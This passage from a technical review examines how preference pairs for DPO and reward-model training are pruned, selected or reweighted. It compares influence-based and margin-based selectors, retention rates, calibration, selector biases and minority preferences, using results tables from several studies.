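Other causes seem at least as likely. Influence predicts the effect of a very small change to the model, but training on a third of the data takes many steps, and the prediction becomes less accurate as the model moves away from the parameters at which the gradients were calculated. Influence also scores each pair separately. The highest-scoring pairs all have gradients that point in nearly the same direction as the average validation gradient, so a selection made up of them lacks variety.

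The middle third is also safer because it includes the pairs that the model has already learned. Their influence is close to zero, and they barely change the model.

### Replacing the gradients

Zhang and colleagues would keep the pairs whose influence lies between two cut-offs, a rule they call the truncated influence function. But calculating the influence of 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on an H100 GPU, even for a 1-billion-parameter model. They therefore use two substitutes that need no gradients once the models are trained. The first is the loss difference,

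LossDiff(d) = ℓ(θ; d) − ℓ(θ_val; d),

where θ is a model trained briefly on the training set and θ_val a second model trained on the validation set. If θ_val were a single gradient step away from θ, the loss difference would be proportional to the influence without the Hessian. In reality θ_val is many steps away, but for Qwen3-0.6B the correlation with influence still reached 0.77. The second substitute is the implicit margin under θ. Its correlation with influence reached 0.67 for the Llama model but had dropped to 0.06 by the fifth pass, probably because wide margins had by then shrunk the gradients of the pairs the model had learned.

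Their rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if both numbers are in the middle of their ranges:

lower cut-off < LossDiff(d) < upper cut-off, and lower cut-off < implicit margin(d) < upper cut-off,

with separate cut-offs for each. Dropping the top and bottom 10% by each measure in turn leaves 80% of 80%, or 64%. For two of the smaller models they kept 52% and 56%. Scoring the 5,000 pairs this way took 5 minutes instead of 10 hours, not counting the time to train the two models.

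The main experiment used 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs for training and 12,227 for validation. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval's prompts after DPO. The opponent is the same model before DPO, so these numbers are not comparable with AlpacaEval 2 scores. The reward-model column gives results for training on pairs with a large explicit margin.

| Model | Pairs kept | Full set | Random | Reward model | LossDiff-IRM |
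|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 64% | 78.4 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 63.9 | 64.1 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 52% | 66.2 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia 410M | 56% | 73.5 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

Averaged over four benchmarks, LossDiff-IRM beat the full set by 7 to 12 points, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that the selection helps, because random subsets of the same size did no better than the full set for most models. Its lead over the reward-model filter was smaller, especially on Qwen, where a score from Huang and colleagues that combines both margins also did about as well as LossDiff-IRM. Zhang and colleagues call their win rates length-controlled, but they only told the judge to ignore length, and their formula contains no correction for it, so longer answers may account for part of the gains.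 They also looked at benchmark results when they chose the cut-offs.

For the two larger models, most of the improvement came from the loss difference. Selecting 80% of the pairs by loss difference alone gave Llama a win rate of 84.4%, while dropping pairs by implicit margin alone gave 77.3%, slightly below training on the full set. For the Pythia models, the two measures worked about equally well. Zhang and colleagues tested exact influence only on Pythia 410M, where selecting pairs from the middle of the range gave a win rate of 86.2%, close to the 85.2% from the rule that needs less compute.

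They conclude that a pair's value depends on the model, because the selections differed between models, though less within the Pythia family. But some difference is inevitable, and two unrelated selections that each keep 64% of the pairs would still, on average, have 64% of their chosen pairs in common. They also didn't run the obvious test of training one model on the pairs selected for another.

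### The validation set defines value

In the two-pair example, B has the higher influence because the held-out pair involves correctness. If the two held-out responses differed only in politeness, B's influence would be zero, and a selector would discard the pairs that train the reward model to score correct answers higher.

To measure how much this matters, Min and colleagues took 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH and reversed 6.6% of the labels so that the longer response won. They then tested whether influence could find the reversed pairs, using the probability that a reversed pair ranks as more harmful than an unreversed one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

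| Validation set | Probability |
|---|---|
| HH pairs in which the shorter response won | 0.80 |
| HH pairs in which the longer response won | 0.20 |
| HelpSteer2 pairs in which the shorter response won | 0.62 |

With the second validation set, the ranking was almost exactly reversed, so a developer who pruned by it would have kept the bad labels and removed good ones. The third set shows that even a suitable validation set works less well if its prompts and responses come from a different source.

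Influence on the first validation set also helped find errors in the original HH labels. Annotators who did not know the labels reviewed the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence and judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. They agreed with the label on 38 of the 100 harmful pairs, so dropping all 100 would also remove many good pairs.

Correcting for one bias can introduce the opposite one. When Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the most harmful 9.8% of the altered training pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on held-out pairs in which the shorter response won, but fell from 45% to 38% on those in which the longer one won. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs, rose from 47% to 49%, still no better than guessing. The reward model had mostly learned to score shorter answers higher, and the 14-point gain was measured on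 the same pairs used to decide which labels to reverse.

Random errors in the validation set do less damage. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 40% of their validation labels, Llama's win rate fell from 87.1% to 80.4%, still above the 78.4% reached with the full set. Random reversals weaken the average gradient but mostly preserve its direction. LossDiff-IRM also drops equal shares from both ends, so, unlike a rule that drops only the harmful end, it would keep the same pairs even if the loss-difference ranking were completely reversed.

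The validation set's required size depends on what it has to represent. Min and colleagues needed only about 50 pairs to detect the length bias, but length is an easy feature that varies in nearly every pair. If 1% of a collection concerns medical safety, a random validation set of 100 pairs, the size Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used, has a 37% chance of containing no such pair. Influence scores would then not directly measure whether a training pair improves performance on medical safety.

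A developer can instead choose a validation set that represents what the model should learn. Min and colleagues simulated an expert who labelled 432 held-out pairs and a non-expert with different priorities who labelled 8,218 training pairs. Adjusting the non-expert's priorities according to the influence scores raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%, from a starting point of 73%. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also uses target datasets, but weights the training pairs for a reward model.

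Mislabelled validation pairs have a disproportionate effect in the DPO formula, because it weights each validation pair v in proportion to σ(−margin of v), and a wrong label is a common reason for a negative margin. A pair at margin −2 has about seven times the weight of one at margin 2. *PRISM* (2026), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, instead gives more weight to target examples whose better response the model already favours. This should limit the damage from wrong labels, but it also gives less weight to correctly labelled examples that the model still gets wrong.

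## How far a collection can be pruned before generalization suffers

There is no single safe retention rate. Pruning studies have settled on rates from 15% to 90%. A model trained on a subset can match one trained on the full set on average and still do much worse on particular skills. The table lists the rates and the approximate number of pairs they leave.

| Study | Pairs kept first | Collection | Model trained | Test | Chosen rate | Pairs left |
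|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Large explicit margin | HH | Reward models, 3B to 7B | GPT-4 win rate after PPO | 40–60% | 48,000–72,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | Small implicit margin | SHP | Gemma-2 2B reward model | RewardBench | 15% | 58,000 |
| Gao and colleagues | Low validation loss | UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B and others, DPO | Win rate under ArmoRM | 50% | 31,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Middle of two scores | UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1 8B, DPO | Win rate on AlpacaEval's prompts | 64% | 31,000 |
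| Xiao, Kim and colleagues | Easy prompts | UltraFeedback | Tulu 3 8B, DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 70% | 43,000 |
| Yu and colleagues | Prompts that pass RIP | WildChat | Llama-3.1 8B, DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 23% | 4,500 |
| Fein and Aranguiz-Dias | High influence | Short TL;DR pairs | Llama-3.2 1B reward model | Held-out accuracy | 90% | 7,700 |

These rates are not comparable, partly because the collections differ in size. Fifteen percent of SHP is nearly twice as many pairs as half of UltraFeedback. Some collections had also been cleaned more than others before pruning. Anthropic's researchers had already removed the weakest preferences from HH, while WildChat still contained fragments of film scripts. The studies also tested different ranges. Lin and colleagues tested nothing below 40%, so the 40% that worked best for OpenLLaMA may not be the best rate possible.

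Some of the best rates also score barely higher than the rates next to them. On SHP, the reward models of Qi and colleagues scored between 69.8% and 71.1% on RewardBench at every rate from 10% up, including the full set. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, so the standard error is about 0.8 points. This experiment can't distinguish keeping 15% of SHP from keeping all of it, though it shows that keeping 5% is too little.

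Pruning also shortens training if a study fixes the number of passes through the data. A model trained on half of the pairs then takes half as many steps, so if the model overfits in a full pass over all the pairs, pruning will appear to help.

### Losses that an average hides

The table gives accuracy in percent on each section of RewardBench, a detail the overall scores leave out. Qi and colleagues trained the reward models on the full set, a random 10%, or the 10% with the smallest implicit margins.

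| Collection | Reasoning: full set | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: smallest 10% | Hard chat: full set | Hard chat: random 10% | Hard chat: smallest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 83.5 | 63.4 | 61.4 | 68.9 | 64.3 | 77.9 |
| RLHFlow | 77.2 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 70.6 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 64.3 |
| SHP | 56.2 | 55.9 | 55.3 | 60.4 | 51.6 | 63.4 |

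On Skywork, pruning lowered the reasoning score by 22 points and raised the hard chat score by 9, while the overall score fell by only 2. A developer who looked only at the overall score would conclude that pruning did little harm.

The loss on Skywork has little to do with the selection rule. A random 10% lost 20 points as well, and the other three selectors in the comparison (ZIP, DiverseEvol and Selective DPO) also ended up between 62.8% and 64.2%. A tenth of the Skywork set is not enough to preserve what the full set contributes to reasoning.

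RLHFlow shows the opposite pattern. Keeping a random 10% of the pairs lowered the reasoning score by less than 2 points, but keeping the pairs with the smallest margins lowered it by more than 7, and all four selectors did worse than random choice. The selection itself removed something useful, but it is unclear what, because Qi and colleagues don't break down the selected pairs by subject. They also give no error bars.

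Pruning can hurt other skills first. When Qi and colleagues kept only 5% of SHP, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 67.7% on chat and from 79.1% to 61.8% on safety. Reasoning accuracy stayed around 56%, not far above guessing, because SHP barely trains that skill.

### Rare skills

A skill can vanish from a subset because few pairs train it, or because the selector's score depends on the subject. Suppose 300 of 60,000 pairs are about tax law. A random 10% sample keeps about 30. If a reward model gives all tax answers similar scores, a rule that favours large margins may keep only a handful, and the developer will not notice unless the test includes tax questions.

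The arithmetic is certain, but the experiments support this explanation only indirectly. RLHFlow's reasoning scores fit it, as does the drop on grade-school math under Selective DPO, which Gao and colleagues partly reversed by keeping more pairs. Confirming it would require adding back only the pairs for the lost skill and checking whether the skill returns. Djuhera and colleagues came closest with UltraMix, adding pairs for the tasks where performance had dropped, but they changed other things at the same time.

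A developer can guard against such losses by setting quotas. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models to judge how language models use software tools, balances its sample across data sources and strengths of preference. It drops the most complicated examples but keeps pairs with both small and large margins.

### Calibration without near-ties

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the pairs on which it gives one response a 70% chance of winning, that response should win 70%. The usual measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

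expected calibration error = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Confidence here must be the probability of whichever response the reward model favours. Shen and colleagues point out that if it were the probability of the chosen response, only a reward model that is always certain and always right could reach zero error.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model trained without near-ties need not become overconfident, because dropping pairs by the size of their true margin doesn't change the labels on the remaining pairs. If 88% of the labels at margin 2 were right before pruning, 88% still are. The reward model can also learn about ties indirectly. If responses A and B both beat C by 3 points, A and B are tied, even if no pair in the collection compares them.

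Dropping pairs whose labels disagree with a reward model makes the reward model trained on the rest overconfident, even when every dropped label is wrong. Of 1,000 pairs with a true margin of 2, about 120 will have wrong labels. If the selector removes all 120, the remaining labels are unanimous, and the loss keeps falling as the trained model widens its margins without limit. Removing only 60 of them raises the best-fitting margin from 2 to 2.7. Djuhera and colleagues found a non-negligible share of disputed labels in most task categories of the open DPO collections they audited, so this kind of filter affects more than a few odd pairs.

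Few studies have directly measured calibration in pruned reward models. Lin and colleagues found that confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same, but they did not show whether the resulting confidence was too high or well calibrated. When Shen and colleagues added label noise to UltraFeedback, calibration error on RewardBench fell. Since noise pulls predictions towards 50%, the reward models trained on the original labels were probably already overconfident, and cleaning the labels would make them more so.

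How much inflated margins matter depends on how the reward model is used. Picking the best of several answers requires only that they be ranked correctly. PPO weighs the size of the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so inflated margins have the same effect as a weaker penalty. Using the reward model to prune the next collection also relies on its margins.

### Biases of the selector

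If a selector favors long answers, it will tend to assign a large margin to pairs where the longer answer won and treat the label as wrong where the shorter one won. Keeping the large-margin pairs then strengthens the bias toward length in the next model. Min and colleagues showed that this can happen with influence scores, by choosing a validation set in which the longer response always won.

The small-margin subset of Skywork is a milder case. Qi and colleagues selected pairs that were longer than the collection's average, by about 12% for those that no other method selected. But the average rejected response was about 14% longer than the average chosen one in both the full collection and the selected subset, so the selection did not add a length difference that would teach the reward model to favour longer responses.

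Reward models have other habits that a selector could pass on. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained Llama-3.2 1B reward models on 25 overlapping samples from each of two collections of human preferences. One is called PRISM (no relation to the selection method of that name) and has 57,900 pairs. The other, which they call Community, has 137,000. Each pair was in 20 samples and absent from 5, so they could compute

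memorization = average probability of the right choice when trained on the pair − the same average when not trained on it.

A pair that the reward models get right with probability 0.95 after training on it, and 0.55 otherwise, has a score of 0.40.

In both PRISM and Community, the gap between people's ratings of the two responses strongly predicted memorization. With a wider gap, the reward models became more confident about pairs they had trained on, but hardly better on held-out ones. Community is better evidence of this link because its reward models were never given the gap directly, whereas the training loss for PRISM included it, which partly accounts for the result there.

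Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models memorize the wrong pairs, and that they should memorize difficult, controversial comparisons and generalize to obvious ones. This is debatable because memorizing one person's verdict on a controversial pair doesn't help much in predicting another person's. For pruning, the finding matters because a selector's margins on its own training pairs partly measure memorization. Lin and colleagues ranked pairs with a reward model trained on those same pairs. Gao and colleagues used a safer method, scoring every pair with selectors that had not been trained on it.

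In PRISM, the strongest predictor of the reward models' behaviour was which of 21 language models had written the responses. The reward models learned to favour some of these language models, and did especially badly on held-out pairs in which a usually preferred model had written the rejected response. A filter that drops disputed labels would remove many of these pairs, even though they are the ones that could teach a reward model to score a response on its content instead of on which model wrote it.

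### Contested and minority preferences

A disputed label can reflect a different preference as well as a mistake. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer blunt feedback on their writing and 10% prefer gentle feedback. A selector trained on everyone's labels learns to favour blunt feedback and gives a negative margin to most of the pairs that the minority labelled. Random pruning would keep the minority's share of labels on such pairs at about 10%, while an agreement filter could reduce it to almost zero. If the two groups are equally large, the selector may instead assign margins near zero, even though annotators in both groups have clear preferences.

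Accuracy on held-out labels could even rise, if the developer filters those labels in the same way.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) shows that such pairs contain usable information. It trains a separate reward model for each country and filters the data in the opposite direction, keeping pairs that diverge from a global reward model's preferences. Reward models trained with this filter and weighting had higher average accuracy than those trained on random subsets of the same size, drawn three times for each country. The gains were largest for Mexico and Chile. If the divergent labels were only noise, selecting them should have made the reward models worse.

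Verhoeven and colleagues found a related problem in Community. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education than on pairs from others, and had to memorize these people's preferences instead of generalizing to them. This group did not differ from the rest in English proficiency or topics discussed. Most of its members came from a second recruitment wave, so something about that wave, rather than education, may be the cause.

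A filter based on validation loss would probably classify many of this group's pairs as too difficult and drop them. This is easy to check because PRISM and Community record who labelled each pair. A researcher could apply any of the pruning rules and count how many of each annotator's pairs remain.

### When theory favours hard examples

Sorscher and colleagues argued in 2022 that it is best to keep easy examples when data are scarce and hard ones when data are plentiful, as *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) describes their result. A learner with few examples first needs the rough direction of the boundary between the classes, which easy examples provide. With many examples, it already has that direction, and only hard examples, which lie near the boundary, can refine it. The 2022 analysis used methods from statistical physics and did not formally prove that these choices are optimal.

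In this setting, each example is a vector x of N random numbers, and its label is the sign of x · w for some fixed vector w. A selector has its own estimate of w, called w_selector, and measures difficulty by |x · w_selector|, where a small value means a hard example. A linear model then trains on the examples that the selector keeps. This is close to training only the last layer of a reward model, where x would be the difference between the vectors of the two responses and hard examples would be near-ties.

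Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, derive the exact test error for this kind of model and add the quality of the labels as a factor. With plentiful data and an excellent selector, they prove two results for any fixed retention rate:

- If the labels are nearly perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error.
- If the labels come from a flawed source, keeping the easiest examples does.

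They then simulated four cases, combining scarce or plentiful data with good or poor labels, and compared keeping hard examples with random pruning. Using all of the data was best in three of the four cases. Pruning to hard examples was best only when data were plentiful and the labels were good.

In that one favourable case, the later paper by Dohmatob shows that, with squared loss, the error from training on all P examples shrinks in proportion to √(N/P), while the error with the best pruning shrinks in proportion to N/P. For N = 40 and P = 4,000, these ratios are 0.1 and 0.01. The best strategy there keeps only the 2N hardest examples, so it would keep 80 whether the collection held 4,000 or 400,000. When data are scarce, an accurate selector should instead keep some intermediate share of the easiest examples, and a noticeably inaccurate one should not prune at all.

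Two assumptions limit how far this applies to preference pairs. First, the favourable case assumes correct labels even for examples almost on the boundary, where real judges do little better than guess. The result on flawed labels is therefore more relevant to human data, and it agrees with Lin and colleagues' success with large margins on HH. Second, the slow √(N/P) rate is typical of losses such as the squared loss, but the logistic loss in reward models and DPO has an exponentially shrinking tail. Training on all the pairs may therefore already do better than that rate, which would leave less for pruning to improve.

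Pukdee and colleagues ran the closest test on preferences, a synthetic experiment in which pairs with wide margins worked better in small collections and pairs with narrower margins worked better in large ones, as the theory predicts. On UltraFeedback, narrow-margin pairs caught up with wide-margin pairs but never outperformed them.

Real data can also contain hard examples that no model should learn. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) pruned web text for pretraining by perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts the text well. They trained models of 124 million parameters on each subset for the same number of steps, so training length could not explain the differences. Keeping the middle 50% lowered perplexity on test text by about 1% compared with the full set, and keeping the middle 30% did nearly as well. Keeping the most predictable text gave the worst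 results. A middle range also worked for Zhang and colleagues on preference pairs, presumably because in both cases the easy examples are redundant and some of the hard ones contain errors.

A collection can have more data than it needs for chat but too little for reasoning, so the same pruning rule can improve chat and harm reasoning. When Qi and colleagues trained DPO models on a random 10% of each of four collections, the models did about as well on AlpacaEval 2 as those trained on the full sets. For reasoning, however, a tenth of Skywork was far too little.

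Dohmatob and colleagues see such a split in mathematics. They cite an experiment in which a language model trained on 1,000 selected worked solutions scored 56.7% on the AIME competition, compared with 53.3% when trained on the 59,000 they came from. On the hardest AIME questions, however, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 solutions to 64.9% with a million. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two sets of 1,000 solutions came from different collections. On the hard questions, 114,000 solutions also did worse than 10,000, so the collections clearly varied in quality as well as size.

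### Whether the tests would notice

Most of the evidence that pruning is harmless comes from tests that would miss several of these losses. For example, if 8 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts involve a rare skill and the model's win rate on those prompts drops from 50% to zero, its overall win rate falls by half a point, well within the margin of error.

Reward models are also imperfect judges. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared language models using a reward model called UltraRM, which had agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69% of 512 prompts in an earlier check. Using a reward model as the judge is riskier still when it also helped with the pruning, as in Gou and Nguyen's experiment, because a language model trained to match its preferences will score well for that reason alone.

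RewardBench tests a wider range of skills, but only checks which of two responses scores higher, so it can't detect poor calibration. Newer tests would be stricter. RM-Bench tests sensitivity to small differences in content and resistance to style bias. At its hardest level, the worse answer has the better style, so an inherited preference for length or formatting should show there. RewardBench 2 tests margins directly and uses new prompts, whereas most earlier benchmarks, as Malik and colleagues point out, reuse prompts from popular evaluations. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which scaled its curated preference data to millions of pairs, reports that scores on RewardBench 2 also correlate better with results in reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection.

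Results for pruned reward models on either test are hard to find. Lin and colleagues' PPO runs are the main check in reinforcement learning, and the large-margin reward models did well in them even though their accuracy was unchanged. But GPT-4 only compared the resulting answers with HH's chosen responses, which provides little evidence about reasoning or minority preferences.

### Changing the weight or the target instead

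Pruning gives every pair a weight of either one or zero. A developer can also keep all of the pairs and let near-ties count for less. The simplest way is to multiply the loss on each pair by a weight w:

weighted loss = −w log σ(margin).

Another way is to subtract a target margin t:

loss with a target = −log σ(margin − t).

A pair's target margin affects when the model stops learning from it. When the current margin is 2, the weight on the gradient is 0.12 without a target and 0.50 with a target of 2. Clear pairs can have a high target so that the model keeps separating the two responses, while near-ties can have a low one. Neither method saves training compute, because every pair stays in the collection.

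Chittepu and colleagues get their targets by showing an annotator two preference pairs and asking in which one the chosen response is preferred more strongly. The model's current margin on the weaker pair then becomes the target for the stronger pair, limited to a fixed range to keep training stable. The gradient passes only through the stronger pair.

The experiments used two ways of choosing which preference pairs to compare. In the balanced version, every pair appears equally often as the stronger one. In the random version, pairs are drawn at random, so a pair stronger than 90% of the others is trained on in about 90% of its comparisons, and a near-tie weaker than 90% of the others in only about 10%. Random drawing therefore amounts to soft pruning by rank. The table shows results in percent for Llama-3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, averaged over six runs, with comparisons based on UltraFeedback's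 own ratings.

| Method | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench: reasoning | RewardBench: overall | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | 75.9 | 75.5 | 11.7 |
| Same target for every pair | 71.2 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 11.7 |
| Rating gap as target | 71.9 | 78.1 | 77.5 | 12.4 |
| Rating gap as weight | 72.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 11.0 |
| Compared pairs, balanced | 80.0 | 69.8 | 76.7 | 12.3 |
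| Compared pairs, random | 71.1 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 14.2 |

The balanced version gained 9 points in accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection but lost 6 points on reasoning. Chittepu and colleagues found that it classified more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones. The random version did not change accuracy on the held-out pairs, yet it had the best overall score and win rate. Held-out accuracy on the training collection is therefore a poor guide to whether a model generalizes.

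Another, more realistic experiment used 5,000 pairs, with GPT-4.1-mini as the annotator. The length-controlled win rate was 7.7% with plain DPO, 11.1% with the random version and 10.4% with the rating gap as the target. The last two are too close to separate. Overall RewardBench scores were about equal. None of the comparisons includes a model trained with the near-ties deleted, so they don't show whether soft pruning beats ordinary pruning.

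Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, set the targets without extra labels. Their method, γ-PO, raises the target for pairs on which the model already has a wide margin and lowers it for pairs near zero, with a penalty that keeps the targets from drifting too far apart. They show that this approximates label smoothing, which treats each label as having some probability ε of being wrong:

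smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss with the given label + ε × loss with the label reversed.

In γ-PO, ε is larger for pairs with a small margin. In the γ-PO paper's experiments, using one fixed ε for all pairs raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by only about a point on Llama-3 and Mistral. Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised that rate by 6.5 points for Mistral and from 34.1% to 39.0% for Qwen-2.5, though Qwen's ordinary win rate rose by only one point. Like every rule based on the model's own margins, γ-PO can't distinguish a true near-tie from a pair the model has yet to learn, so it lowers the target for both.

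*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) combines deletion with a change to the loss. It removes a pair if its margin is negative at the start and falls further during a trial run, which is a more careful test for a wrong label than a negative margin alone. It then keeps pairs with small margins only some of the time, mixes wide and narrow margins in every training batch, and adds a loss term that rewards wider margins. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points in length-controlled win rate for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Its printed formula for sampling pairs gives those with small margins a higher chance of being kept, the reverse of what the text describes, so the formula probably contains a sign error.

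Deleting pairs can help even when the remaining pairs are weighted. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* reports that, in experiments on country-specific reward models, filtering and weighting together gave higher average accuracy than weighting alone.
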